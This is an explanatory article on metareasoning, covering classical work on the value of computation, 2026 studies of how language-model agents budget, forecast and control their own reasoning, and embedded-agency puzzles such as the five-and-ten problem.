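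In the fourth world, thinking for one to three cycles and then moving was nearly optimal. The metareasoning agent often did well too, but it occasionally drifted into a cell for which it had no record of earlier falls in the bounds. While it thought again to obtain one, the wind carried it into another unfamiliar cell. Lin and colleagues also tried looking several cycles ahead, but prediction errors accumulated and performance was poor.

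Myopic metareasoning had already worked in Othello in the late 1980s. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* showed that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, but their Othello program relied on it anyway. The program examined significantly fewer positions than a standard search program that judged positions the same way, and still beat it soundly.

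Any rule that takes little compute fails in some cases. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) proves this for rules that decide when to stop using only the planner's own cost estimates. The proof uses two problems with identical estimates at every depth of planning. Deeper planning improves the real result in one problem and worsens it in the other. The rule has to stop at the same depth in both, so it does badly in at least one of them.

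In Lin and colleagues' test worlds, planning and moving carry a penalty, but the metareasoner's own calculation does not. Callaway and colleagues did account for the time this calculation takes. In their simulated emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and one supercomputer that can simulate the damage to one city at a time. A simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing which city to simulate next took about 1 millisecond with 10 cities and 3 milliseconds with 30. Even when Callaway and colleagues assumed 3.6 seconds, choosing used up the time for at most one simulation, and it led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

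The choice was this fast because the computer had already learned a formula for the value of a simulation. The formula combines the value of one more computation, the value of perfect information and the cost of computing. Callaway and colleagues did not count the training time because an agent can use the formula many times. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman had similarly suggested working out control rules in advance for a program that advises doctors whether to put a patient on a ventilator. Such a program can keep refining its estimate of the risk while the patient struggles to breathe, and calculating the value of further refinement can itself cause significant delay.

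### Choosing without pricing thought

Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that metareasoning doesn't simplify the agent's problem. An ideal agent looks for the policy π with the highest utility U(π), while a metareasoning agent looks for the one with the highest U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. But U − C is another utility function, so the agent still has to find a maximum among the same policies. The new problem is usually harder, and solving it restarts the regress. Ortega and colleagues accept that metareasoning may still be useful to an agent.

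Their alternative is an agent that tries to maximize U and runs out of resources at a time it cannot predict. To an observer, its choice looks like a compromise between utility and deliberation cost, but the agent never calculated that cost.

To describe this compromise mathematically, Ortega and colleagues model deliberation as a random search. If a fraction p of the candidates would do, the agent has to draw 1/p of them on average. They require the cost of a search to depend continuously on p, to rise as p falls, and to add up when the agent narrows the search in stages. Only a logarithm meets all these requirements, so the cost is (1/α) log(1/p), where α is a positive number. Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose x before deliberating, and P(x) the probability afterwards. The agent's choices then maximize a quantity called the free energy:

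Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The first sum is the expected utility, and the second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its initial tendencies. A small α keeps the agent close to Q, and a large α brings it close to perfect optimization.

An agent can behave this way without calculating the formula. It draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability e^(α(U − U*)), where U* is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it draws another. Suppose 1% of the options have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. With α at 0, the agent takes the first option it draws. With α at 5, it draws about 60 options on average and gets a good one 60% of the time. With α at 10, it draws about 100 and nearly always gets a good one. These figures are practically the same for a thousand options as for a million.

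This procedure has no higher levels, but something still has to determine α. An agent that chose its own α would be deciding how hard to search, which is the question that started the regress. The logarithm also fits some costs badly. Going from 10 expected draws to 100 adds as much to the logarithmic cost as going from 100 to 1,000, but if every draw uses the same amount of computation, the second increase uses ten times as much extra computation.

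The objection that the higher-level problem is harder applies mainly to agents that try to solve it exactly. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, agree that the higher-level problem is always at least as hard as the original. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of a reward, and find that the number of higher-level states grows exponentially with the number of rounds and options. But they prove that computations that will not change the agent's next action are wasteful, and that the returns to looking further ahead shrink geometrically. In their simulations, limiting the agent to one computation at each step gave the same results as higher limits of up to eight.

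### Adding up the levels

Suppose that thinking about the original choice costs c, and that each higher level costs a fixed fraction r of the level below. The first n levels then cost

c + rc + r²c + … + rⁿ⁻¹c = c(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the total approaches c/(1 − r) and never exceeds it. If r is 1, every level adds another c, and if r is above 1, every level adds more than the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

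| Ratio r | Total cost of all levels if c is $8 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $8.89 |
| 0.5 | $16 |
| 0.9 | $80 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A finite total can still be too high. The shopkeeper's best plan was to study for two hours, at a cost of $8, and working out that two hours was best took another hour, so r was 0.5. If every further level also took half as long as the one below, the total cost would be $16 and the shopkeeper would net $72. Skipping the calculation and studying for a guessed one hour would net $78.

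The time spent on each level also can't keep shrinking forever on a real machine. If an agent spent two hours thinking, and each higher level of thinking about thinking took a tenth as long as the level below it, the thirteenth higher level would take less than a nanosecond. The formula therefore shows whether an agent has time for many levels, not whether it could complete infinitely many.

The ratio also changes from one problem to another. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) divides an agent's total time into the time it spends on the problem, the time it spends planning how to solve it, and a small constant time for deciding how to divide the rest. In one example, the agent takes 0.01 seconds to work out that it should think for 9.16 seconds, a ratio of about one to 900. If the penalty for delay doubles, the ideal thinking time falls to 2.23 seconds,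 but working it out still takes 0.01 seconds, so the ratio is about four times as high.

When planning makes the later work more efficient, the ideal amount of planning depends on the urgency too. In one version of Horvitz and Breese's model, the agent's result after planning for p seconds and working for w seconds is worth

1 − 1/[(1 + p)w] − c(p + w),

where c is now the cost of each second. If c is 0.001, the agent should plan for 9 seconds and work for 10. If c is 0.125, it should plan for 1 second and work for 2. The ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.5 although the task is the same. In language-model agents, according to *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), deciding what work to do becomes work in its own right as runs grow longer.

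An agent can often stop thinking without knowing the ratio. Let G be the most that further thinking could improve its decision, and let m be the cost of the cheapest further computation. Further thinking at any level takes at least one computation, so it costs at least m and gains at most G. If G is smaller than m, the agent should act at once, and it doesn't need to examine each level. A similar comparison works for a single level. The shopkeeper's calculation, for example, costs $4 but could improve on the result of a guess by only $2.

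The agent needs a quick way to find G, or at least an upper bound on it. Lin and colleagues' planning program happens to provide one, because it keeps both lower and upper bounds on cost. If the current plan will cost at most 50 and no plan can cost less than 48, further thinking can save at most 2. If each cycle of thinking costs 10, the agent can therefore act immediately. The shopkeeper has no bound this tight. A perfect price would bring in $36 more than the usual one, which leaves plenty of room for thinking at $4 an hour, and the shopkeeper would have to do the calculation to discover that it was worth only $2.

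For an agent that is free to stop, a high ratio makes the regress shorter, since the next level soon takes more effort than its possible gain could justify. The problem is harder when the agent has the resources for the next level and the possible gain is large or unknown. An agent that cannot tell whether another hour of planning would save one dollar or a million has no bound on the gain to weigh against that hour, so it has to estimate what its own thinking is worth.

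## Can current AI agents judge what their own thinking is worth?

Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of computation for narrow classes of problems. An agent built on a large language model meets a much wider range of tasks, but it can read a task and predict how much work it will take. Several research groups tested such judgments in 2026, and the models did poorly. Agents did better when they could find out whether a first attempt had worked, or when a separate controller directed their thinking.

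### Forecasting the cost of a software fix

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of 500 real software issues four times. Each issue came with the code it concerned and tests for a fix. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. In separate runs, the same agent had to estimate how many tokens it would use to fix the issue, instead of fixing it. It could look through the code and run commands before giving its estimate.

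The forecasts correlated only weakly to moderately with actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of the tokens it would write, which means those forecasts account for about 15% of the variation in use. Most models were even worse at forecasting how many tokens they would read. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so this number depends on how many steps it takes and which files it opens.

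All eight models also underestimated their use. An operator with records of past jobs could correct for this by scaling the forecasts up, but that wouldn't fix the low correlation, because the model would still be wrong about which issues led to the highest use.

Some of the error has little to do with self-knowledge. When a model worked on the same issue four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. No forecast could predict such differences. Software developers' estimates of difficulty also predicted token use poorly. About one in 15 of the issues they expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue they expected to take over an hour.

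Token use also doesn't measure the value of the work. Across repeated runs on the same issue, success rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the next lowest, then levelled off. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 issues that all of them failed to fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop.

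### What a forecast costs

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 would have done better to start the task without a forecast, because forecasting cost more than twice as much as the task itself. Cheaper forecasts were not necessarily worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts correlated most strongly with actual use, and GPT-5.2's correlated moderately. The last column of the table applies the cost-ratio criterion, assuming that each further level costs the same fraction of the level below.

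| Model | Cost of the forecast, as a multiple of the task | Total cost of the task and all higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 | More than 2 | No limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | 1.47 times the task |
| GPT-5.2 | Less than 0.06 | Less than 1.07 times the task |

That assumption is untested. Bai and colleagues measured only one level and did not ask a model to forecast the cost of its own forecast. The ratio could be very different at the second level, since an agent can inspect code but not a forecast it hasn't made yet.

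Whether a forecast is worth its cost depends on how much the agent can gain by acting on it. Suppose a fix is worth $2, and half of all issues cost $1 to fix while the other half cost $3. An agent that attempts every issue spends $2 per issue on average and gains nothing. With a perfect forecast, it could skip the expensive issues and gain an average of 50 cents per issue. With a forecast that is right 70% of the time, which here is a correlation of 0.4, it would gain 20 cents. If that forecast costs 6% as much as an average fix, or 12 cents, the agent still gains 8 cents. If it costs 32%, or 64 cents, the agent loses money, and would even if the forecast were perfect.

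### Dividing a budget among exam questions

An agent with several tasks and one budget has to compare the tasks, but it may not need an exact forecast to do this reasonably well. If two questions look equally hard and one is worth 15 points while the other is worth 1, the agent should start with the 15-point question.

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once, and had a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could take the questions in any order, skip some, or come back to them later. Five were open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

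The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared and ran short of tokens for the later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.17 in exams of 5 questions and −0.48 in exams of 20. Point values made almost no difference, with correlations between 0 and 0.11. Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect shrank as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models kept going once they were in the middle of a hard question, rather than planning to use more tokens on it.

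The study also tested whether the models at least chose worthwhile questions. It had them answer each question alone with a large budget, which showed roughly how many tokens the question took and so how many points it offered per token. On a tight budget, a question worth 6 points that takes 500 tokens is a better choice than one worth 10 points that takes 2,000. In exams of 10 questions with random point values, arranged from easy to hard, the questions the models worked on overlapped with the best ones by 59%, the same as chance, and with the earliest ones by 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong even with the large budget.

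Finding the best selection is a version of the knapsack problem, which Conitzer and Sandholm used to prove that dividing up thinking time can be computationally hard. That hardness would explain selections that fell a little short of the best one, but not these, which were no better than chance.

The order of the questions had a large effect on the score. When the easy questions were worth the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average if the hard questions came first than if the easy ones did, because they still tended to start at the top. Telling models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models seriously attempted 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But the effort they put into a question still had little to do with how many points it was worth.

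For comparison, Fan and colleagues gave the models each question separately with an equal share of the budget, a rule that requires no judgment. In exams of 5 questions, four of the seven models did better when they divided the budget themselves. In exams of 20, all seven did worse when they divided it themselves, by 5 points on average. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model that sees one question at a time also has less to distract it. The token counts for individual questions are approximate, since the researchers used question labels in the model's reasoning to tell which question it was working on.

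### Choosing how hard to think

Many models now have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that controls how much they think. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared the levels on eight newer models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, command-line work and software issues.

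Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but the extra effort was often wasteful. On tasks that a model could solve at every level, the most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 steps on tasks that took it 5.4 steps at low effort, and the total cost was more than four times as high.

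Models also failed at higher effort on some tasks they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 command-line tasks at high effort. At the next level up it solved 73, including five it had previously failed, but it failed eight it had previously solved. Each model attempted these tasks only once per level, so luck may explain such reversals. Sun and colleagues found similar reversals in a set of repeated runs, at rates comparable to chance.

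The researchers then let the models choose their own level. Before starting, a model read the task and the list of levels, and named the lowest level at which it predicted it would succeed. These choices did not consistently beat random assignment.

About 12,000 of these choices cost $44 in total, or less than half a cent each. GPT-5.6-sol's work on a software issue that it could solve at every level cost an average of $0.27 to $1.24, depending on the level. Deciding how to think therefore cost far less than the thinking itself, but the decision was of little use. Although a low relative cost keeps extra levels of deliberation affordable, an agent gains nothing from a level at which it can only guess.

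The models had little chance to do better in this test because they had to choose at their lowest reasoning level, from the task description alone, and reply in a single line. A model that could first look through the code, as in the forecasting experiment, might choose better, but making the choice would take more computation.

An agent may not learn much about effort from experience either. If it succeeds at high effort, it doesn't learn whether low effort would have been enough. Sun and colleagues compare effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the customer can't tell whether the work was needed even after the car is running again. To learn from its record, the agent would have to repeat some tasks at other effort levels, which would take extra compute.

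### Trying the cheap option first

An agent can avoid the prediction by trying low effort first and seeing whether it works. In what Sun and colleagues call naïve laddering, the agent starts at its lowest reasoning level and, if an outside check shows that it failed, starts again at the highest.

Laddering solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, for every model and every type of task. This was inevitable because the researchers worked out the results from runs they had already recorded, and counted a task as solved if either attempt had succeeded. Cost is the more informative measure, since the agent sometimes pays for two attempts. The median saving was 25% on the mathematics problems, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the software issues. On the command-line tasks, laddering was cheaper for four models and more expensive for the other four, including DeepSeek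 V4 Flash, for which it cost 88% more.

Suppose that a low-effort attempt costs L and succeeds with probability s, and that a top-effort attempt costs H. Laddering then costs

L + (1 − s)H

on average, which is less than H if L is less than sH. If L is $1, H is $4 and s is 60%, for example, laddering costs $2.60. But if low effort succeeds only 20% of the time, it costs $4.20, and the agent should start at the top. The agent therefore still needs a rough idea of its chances, although it can get this from its overall record without judging each task.

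Some of the benefit comes simply from having a second attempt. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues used published runs on another 113 software tasks. In each row of the table, the agent retries only after a failure.

| First and second attempts | GPT-5.6-sol: solved | Cost per task | Claude Sonnet 5: solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | 43.8% | $3.81 |
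| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 | 59.0% | $10.99 |
| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 | 64.2% | $17.61 |

Making two attempts at the higher level solves the most tasks, but it costs about 60% more than laddering for both models. For GPT-5.6-sol, it raises the success rate by 3.1 percentage points for an extra $2.25 per task, or about $73 per additional solution. Whether that is worth the money depends on the value of a solved task.

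### Why the check has to be reliable

Laddering works only if the agent finds out when it has failed. In the example with the $1 and $4 attempts, suppose that top effort solves everything that low effort does, plus half of the rest, for a total of 80%. With a perfect check, laddering also solves 80%. If the check misses half of the failures, the agent submits those wrong answers instead of retrying them, and it solves only 70%. Its average cost also falls to $1.80, so part of the apparent saving comes from unnoticed failures. A check that rejects correct answers makes the agent pay for retries it doesn't need.

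An agent may fail to catch its own errors. In one command-line task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest tested effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the task's official test. The low-effort run passed. Sun and colleagues also found that agents generally verified their work more at higher effort, on both solved and failed tasks.

Software projects often have tests that can serve as an outside check, and a computer can check a formal proof. A business plan or a medical opinion has no equivalent, and the real result may arrive only after it is too late to try again. The reported savings also count only the cost of the attempts, not of checking them. If an expert needs an hour to check an attempt, that could easily cost more than the thinking it saves.

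### What delay does to the value of thinking

Token prices leave out the time people spend waiting. Sun and colleagues added a charge of $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, for the time a model takes to write its output. For software issues that GPT-5.6-sol could solve at every effort level, this raised the average cost at the highest tested level from $1.24 to $4.62.

At that wage, a minute of waiting costs 56 cents. If another minute of thinking would make the result worth only 50 cents more, it isn't worthwhile even if the tokens are free. The same minute may be worthwhile if the user is busy with something else, because the delay then costs much less. The value of a computation therefore depends partly on what the user is doing, which the agent may not know. Counting the cost of waiting can also change which method is best. On the command-line tasks, laddering with GPT-5.6-luna costs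 8% more than always using top effort when only the model's charges are counted, but 5% less when waiting is included.

Deadlines, the subject of *Late but Valuable*, have a more abrupt effect. Suppose an answer is worth $10 if it is correct and on time, and one more minute of thinking would raise the chance of it being correct from 70% to 80%. With plenty of time, that minute is worth $1. If it also brings a 20% risk of missing the deadline, taking it lowers the answer's expected value from $7 to $6.40. Deadlines also make laddering riskier, because a failed first attempt may leave no time for the second.

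### A controller that pays for its own thinking

The agents in the effort experiment made one quick choice before they started. The system in *Thinking Before Thinking* instead reasons at length throughout the task about what to do next. Its controller assigns work to other model calls, known as workers. In each round, the controller assesses the results so far, proposes several next steps, evaluates them against the remaining budget, and sends instructions to the workers. It evaluates the steps in words and does not calculate a value of computation.

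The comparison system used the same workers but chose each action in a single call. Both systems had the same limit on model calls, and the controller's calls counted toward it. The tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on four sets of problems. At the largest budgets, the system with the elaborate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of about 4 points.

With smaller budgets, the controller could lower scores. In one set of problems, agents had to rebuild a program they could run but whose code they couldn't see. With a limit of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the elaborate controller and 62.7% without it. With 1,200 calls, it scored 67.2% with the controller and 65.3% without it. The controller uses part of the budget, and a short run gives it less work to improve.

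Both systems had a limit of 1,200 calls, but they did not use the same number. On the same set of problems with GPT-5.5, the simpler system stopped after about 18% of its calls and scored 63.7%, while the elaborate controller used roughly five times as many and scored 71.5%. The controller was therefore better at finding useful ways to use a large budget, which is different from getting more out of each call. The limit also applied to calls rather than tokens or time, and calls can differ greatly in length.

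The controller sometimes judged the work well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote mathematical proofs, the workers' confidence ratings ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than guessing. The controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. A second look by the same model can thus provide part of the benefit of an outside check. But the advantage was much smaller in other cases, and the system did worse on chess problems with the controller than without it. A preliminary look at those chess runs suggested that extra checking had led the system to abandon correct answers.

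### Learning when to stop

A controller can also learn from results. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to supervise a separate reasoning model. The controller takes no part in solving the problem. At the end of a paragraph of reasoning, it either lets the reasoner continue or tells it to be concise, skip ahead or finish.

In training, the controller received a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and between 1 and 1.5 for a correct one, with higher rewards for shorter reasoning. Three correct attempts at the same problem that took 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would receive 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The penalty for a wrong answer was the same at any length, so stopping the reasoner too early to answer correctly did not increase the reward.

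On four sets of mathematics and science problems, the controller raised the reasoner's average accuracy from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut token use by 47%. It also worked without further training on reasoners it had never supervised. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1%, and token use fell by more than half. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner, accuracy stayed about the same while token use fell by 46%.

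Larger models did worse as controllers with only instructions and no training. GPT-5.6-Luna shortened the reasoning more than the trained controller did, but accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 73.5% to 53.0%. Before training, the small model also cut reasoning too short. On the hardest problems in one test, it prompted the reasoner to be concise 87% of the time and let it continue less than 1% of the time, compared with 77% after training. The larger models had to judge a weaker model's thinking rather than their own, and they may have overestimated how quickly it could finish.

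The token counts in these results include the one line the controller writes per decision but not what it reads. However, Wen and colleagues report that the combined system finishes substantially faster than the reasoner alone on the same amount of computer memory. The training reward counted only the reasoner's tokens, so the controller never learned to limit the computation it uses for its own decisions. The token counts also exclude the computation used for training.

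### Comparing two futures

The value of thinking at one step often appears several steps later. A little more thought before changing a calendar, for instance, may prevent a mistake that takes many steps to repair. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *PORA* by saving an agent's exact situation partway through a task and finishing the task twice from there, once with a short reasoning allowance at that step and once with a long one. The difference between the two outcomes is an estimate of what the longer reasoning was worth.

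They then trained a very small controller, with fewer than 5,000 adjustable numbers, to predict these differences. It chooses long reasoning if the score

U = Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H

is at least zero. Q is the predicted improvement in the final result, G is the predicted saving in later work, and λ sets how much that saving counts. O measures how large a share of the remaining budget the longer reasoning would take, and H measures how far it would leave the agent short of tokens for later steps. The controller learns the prices p₁ and p₂ along with its predictions.

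In some of the tests, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for the whole task and a limit of either 128 or 1,024 at each step. Suppose it has ten steps left and both prices are at their starting value of 0.05. Ignoring any savings in later work, long reasoning has to raise the chance of success by about half a percentage point if 8,000 tokens remain, but by about two points if only 2,000 remain. The controller thus takes the shrinking budget into account without solving a separate problem about how to divide it.

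| Tasks | Always short | Always long | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stored information, searchable memory | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Questions about stored information, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The controller did clearly better than both fixed rules in the first row, but worse than always reasoning at length in the second. In programming, it solved only one more problem out of 126 than always using the long allowance, and its main benefit was that the agent used half as many tokens. When Yan and colleagues trained the controller on the same outcomes but matched them to the wrong situations, it solved ten fewer programming problems, which was worse than always using the short allowance. This suggests that the controller had learned something about when longer reasoning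 helps.

The token saving in programming covers only the model that does the task, not the paired training runs or the separate model that converts text into numbers for the controller. The saving may soon offset the training runs. The agent used about 8,200 tokens per programming problem with the long allowance and 2,100 with the short one, so a pair of similar training runs would use roughly 10,000. The controller saves about 4,100 tokens per problem compared with always reasoning at length, so over three problems it would save more than a pair uses. But each type of task needs its own controller, and researchers must be able to save the situation and replay it from the same point, which they can't do with a real customer conversation.

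The training data also depend on the controller. Saving tokens now is valuable only if the controller will use them well later, so improving the controller changes the value of the choices it learned from. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting new pairs with the improved controller and training it again. They did this once, on tasks involving everyday apps, but one round isn't enough to tell whether the controller would eventually stop changing.

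## Can an agent contain an accurate model of its own deliberation?

Language models forecast their own token use poorly, and better training might correct some of the error. But an agent's forecast of its own deliberation is part of that deliberation, which creates limits that training cannot remove.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only through the controller and can hold all of it in his mind without having to think about himself. Emmy, an embedded agent, is "playing real life". She is made of the same kinds of parts as the world around her, is much smaller than it, and has to predict her own thinking, among other things. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei.

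### Why an agent can't simulate itself in full

Emmy can't hold a complete model of her world because the world includes her. Suppose she has a million bits of memory. A complete record of their contents would fill all of them, leaving no room for anything that uses the record. She could compress some records but not every possible one, because there are fewer short strings of bits than long ones.

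Emmy can know her own program, however. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain a copy of its own source code, and the code may be short. But Emmy can have the code without knowing what she will decide, just as she can know the definition of pi without knowing its billionth digit. She may have to run the code to find out.

Time then becomes the obstacle. Suppose Emmy deliberates for T seconds. She spends w seconds on ordinary thinking and the rest simulating the entire deliberation, including the simulation itself. If a simulation takes at least as long as the process it simulates, T must be at least T + w, which is impossible because w is greater than zero.

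An agent can avoid the regress by forecasting its deliberation faster than it deliberates. If the forecast takes a tenth as long as the whole deliberation, the agent can spend 90 seconds on ordinary thinking and 10 on the forecast, for a total of 100 seconds. To be faster than the deliberation it models, a self-model has to take shortcuts, such as leaving out details or relying on records of similar problems, and these can make it wrong.

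### Forecasts that make themselves false

Even a quick and thorough forecast can fail. Suppose an agent has to turn left or right. It reads a forecast of which way it will turn, and does the opposite. If the forecast is "left", the agent turns right, and if the forecast is "right", it turns left, so no forecast is accurate. This is a diagonal argument, a relative of the one Lipman used to show that an agent can have more computations than states. It relies on four assumptions:

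- The forecast names a definite action, not a probability.
- It concerns the choice that the agent makes after reading it.
- The agent reads it before acting.
- The agent can respond to either forecast by doing the opposite.

If any of the four is missing, an accurate forecast may be possible. An onlooker could forecast the turn correctly and keep the forecast secret. An agent that always follows the forecast would make it true, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever supplies the forecast could then control the agent.

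An agent that budgets its own computation may be unable to forecast its own usage accurately, even if it isn't designed to defy its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts how many tokens it will use in total, including the forecast itself, and skips the job if that number is above 8,000. The forecast takes 1,000 tokens and the job would take another 9,000. No forecast can be correct, because a forecast above 8,000 makes the agent skip the job and use only 1,000 tokens, while any other forecast makes it do the job and use 10,000.

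| Forecast of total use | What the agent does | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8,000 tokens | Skips the job | 1,000 tokens |
| 8,000 tokens or fewer | Does the job | 10,000 tokens |

Any number the agent forecasts will be wrong. The agent can avoid this by making a conditional forecast that it will use 10,000 tokens if it does the job. That forecast can be accurate whether or not the agent does the job.

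Forecasting a probability instead of a definite choice can also make an accurate forecast possible. Let p be the forecast probability that the agent turns left, and let f(p) be the actual probability after it reads the forecast. An accurate forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. If f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden change in behaviour, a fixed point must exist. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1, so it must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive. For example, if the agent turns left with probability 1 − p, the accurate forecast is 50%. The agent that always does the opposite has no fixed point, because its behaviour jumps between certainly turning left and certainly turning right.

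Self-knowledge can also conflict with perfect rationality when nobody announces a forecast. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which an agent can take either 50 cents or a box. The box contains $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the program is deterministic and the agent knows all its logical consequences, so it knows what it will choose. The agent still cannot choose the better option, because the box contains $1 if it will choose the 50 cents and is empty if it will choose the box.

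### The five-and-ten problem

If an agent skips a job, its conditional forecast of what would happen if it did the job is about something that never happens. An agent that knows its own program may be able to prove in advance that it will skip the job, and can then draw absurd conclusions about what would happen if it didn't.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent has complete descriptions of its own program and its situation. It spends a long time looking for a proof that one amount follows if it takes the $5, and a smaller amount if it takes the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, but with enough time it always does:

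1. Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."
2. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, and will take the $5.
3. S is then true. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half holds. The second half holds because standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
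4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, any statement for which one can prove this has a proof itself. S therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

S is true and the agent's logic is sound, so rechecking the proof would not help. The agent's mistake is using S to choose an action, since the second half of S is true only because the agent takes the $5. Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust a successor's proofs.

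A different search rule helps only sometimes. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about what its actions bring, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first one it finds. In this simple situation it takes the $10, because the proof that $10 brings $10 is very short. But when the situation is harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer while the misleading one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

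Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. The probability of getting $10 if the agent takes the $10 is the probability of both events divided by the probability of taking the $10. If the agent is certain it will take the $5, this is zero divided by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be unreasonable. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster, and this may be the only reason it goes left.

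The agent could instead occasionally act at random and observe what happens. It would then sometimes take the $10 and discover that it gets $10. But it must not be able to predict when it will act at random, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Random actions can also have different results from deliberate ones. For example, an employer who can read an applicant's program might overlook a theft that happens by chance, but not a policy of stealing.

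The same trap exists for decisions about thinking. An agent that never checks its work a second time could accept the statement "If I checked again, I would find nothing." It would never see evidence against this, and the belief would keep it from checking.

### Should a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Philosophers had already argued about whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own choices. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn proposed that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing among. Isaac Levi took a similar position, with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

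One of Levi's arguments resembles the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent is certain it will choose rationally. Once it works out that the $5 is the worse choice, it is certain it won't take the $5. Levi held that an act the agent is certain it won't perform is not an available option. Only rational options then remain, so the advice to choose rationally no longer rules anything out.

Another argument concerns betting, the usual way to measure a person's probabilities. Suppose you are 95% sure that you will take the $10, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $20 if you take the $5. By your probabilities, the ticket is worth 5% of $20, or $1. But if you had the ticket, you would take the $5 and end up with $25 instead of $10, so you should be willing to pay up to $15 for it. Because you control the outcome, the price you should be willing to pay doesn't depend on how likely you thought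 it was.

Critics such as James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that this shows only that bets measure such probabilities poorly, not that the probabilities don't exist. Alan Hájek later argued that deliberation and prediction are compatible. A regular customer can be fairly sure of ordering the soup and still seriously consider the other dishes on the menu.

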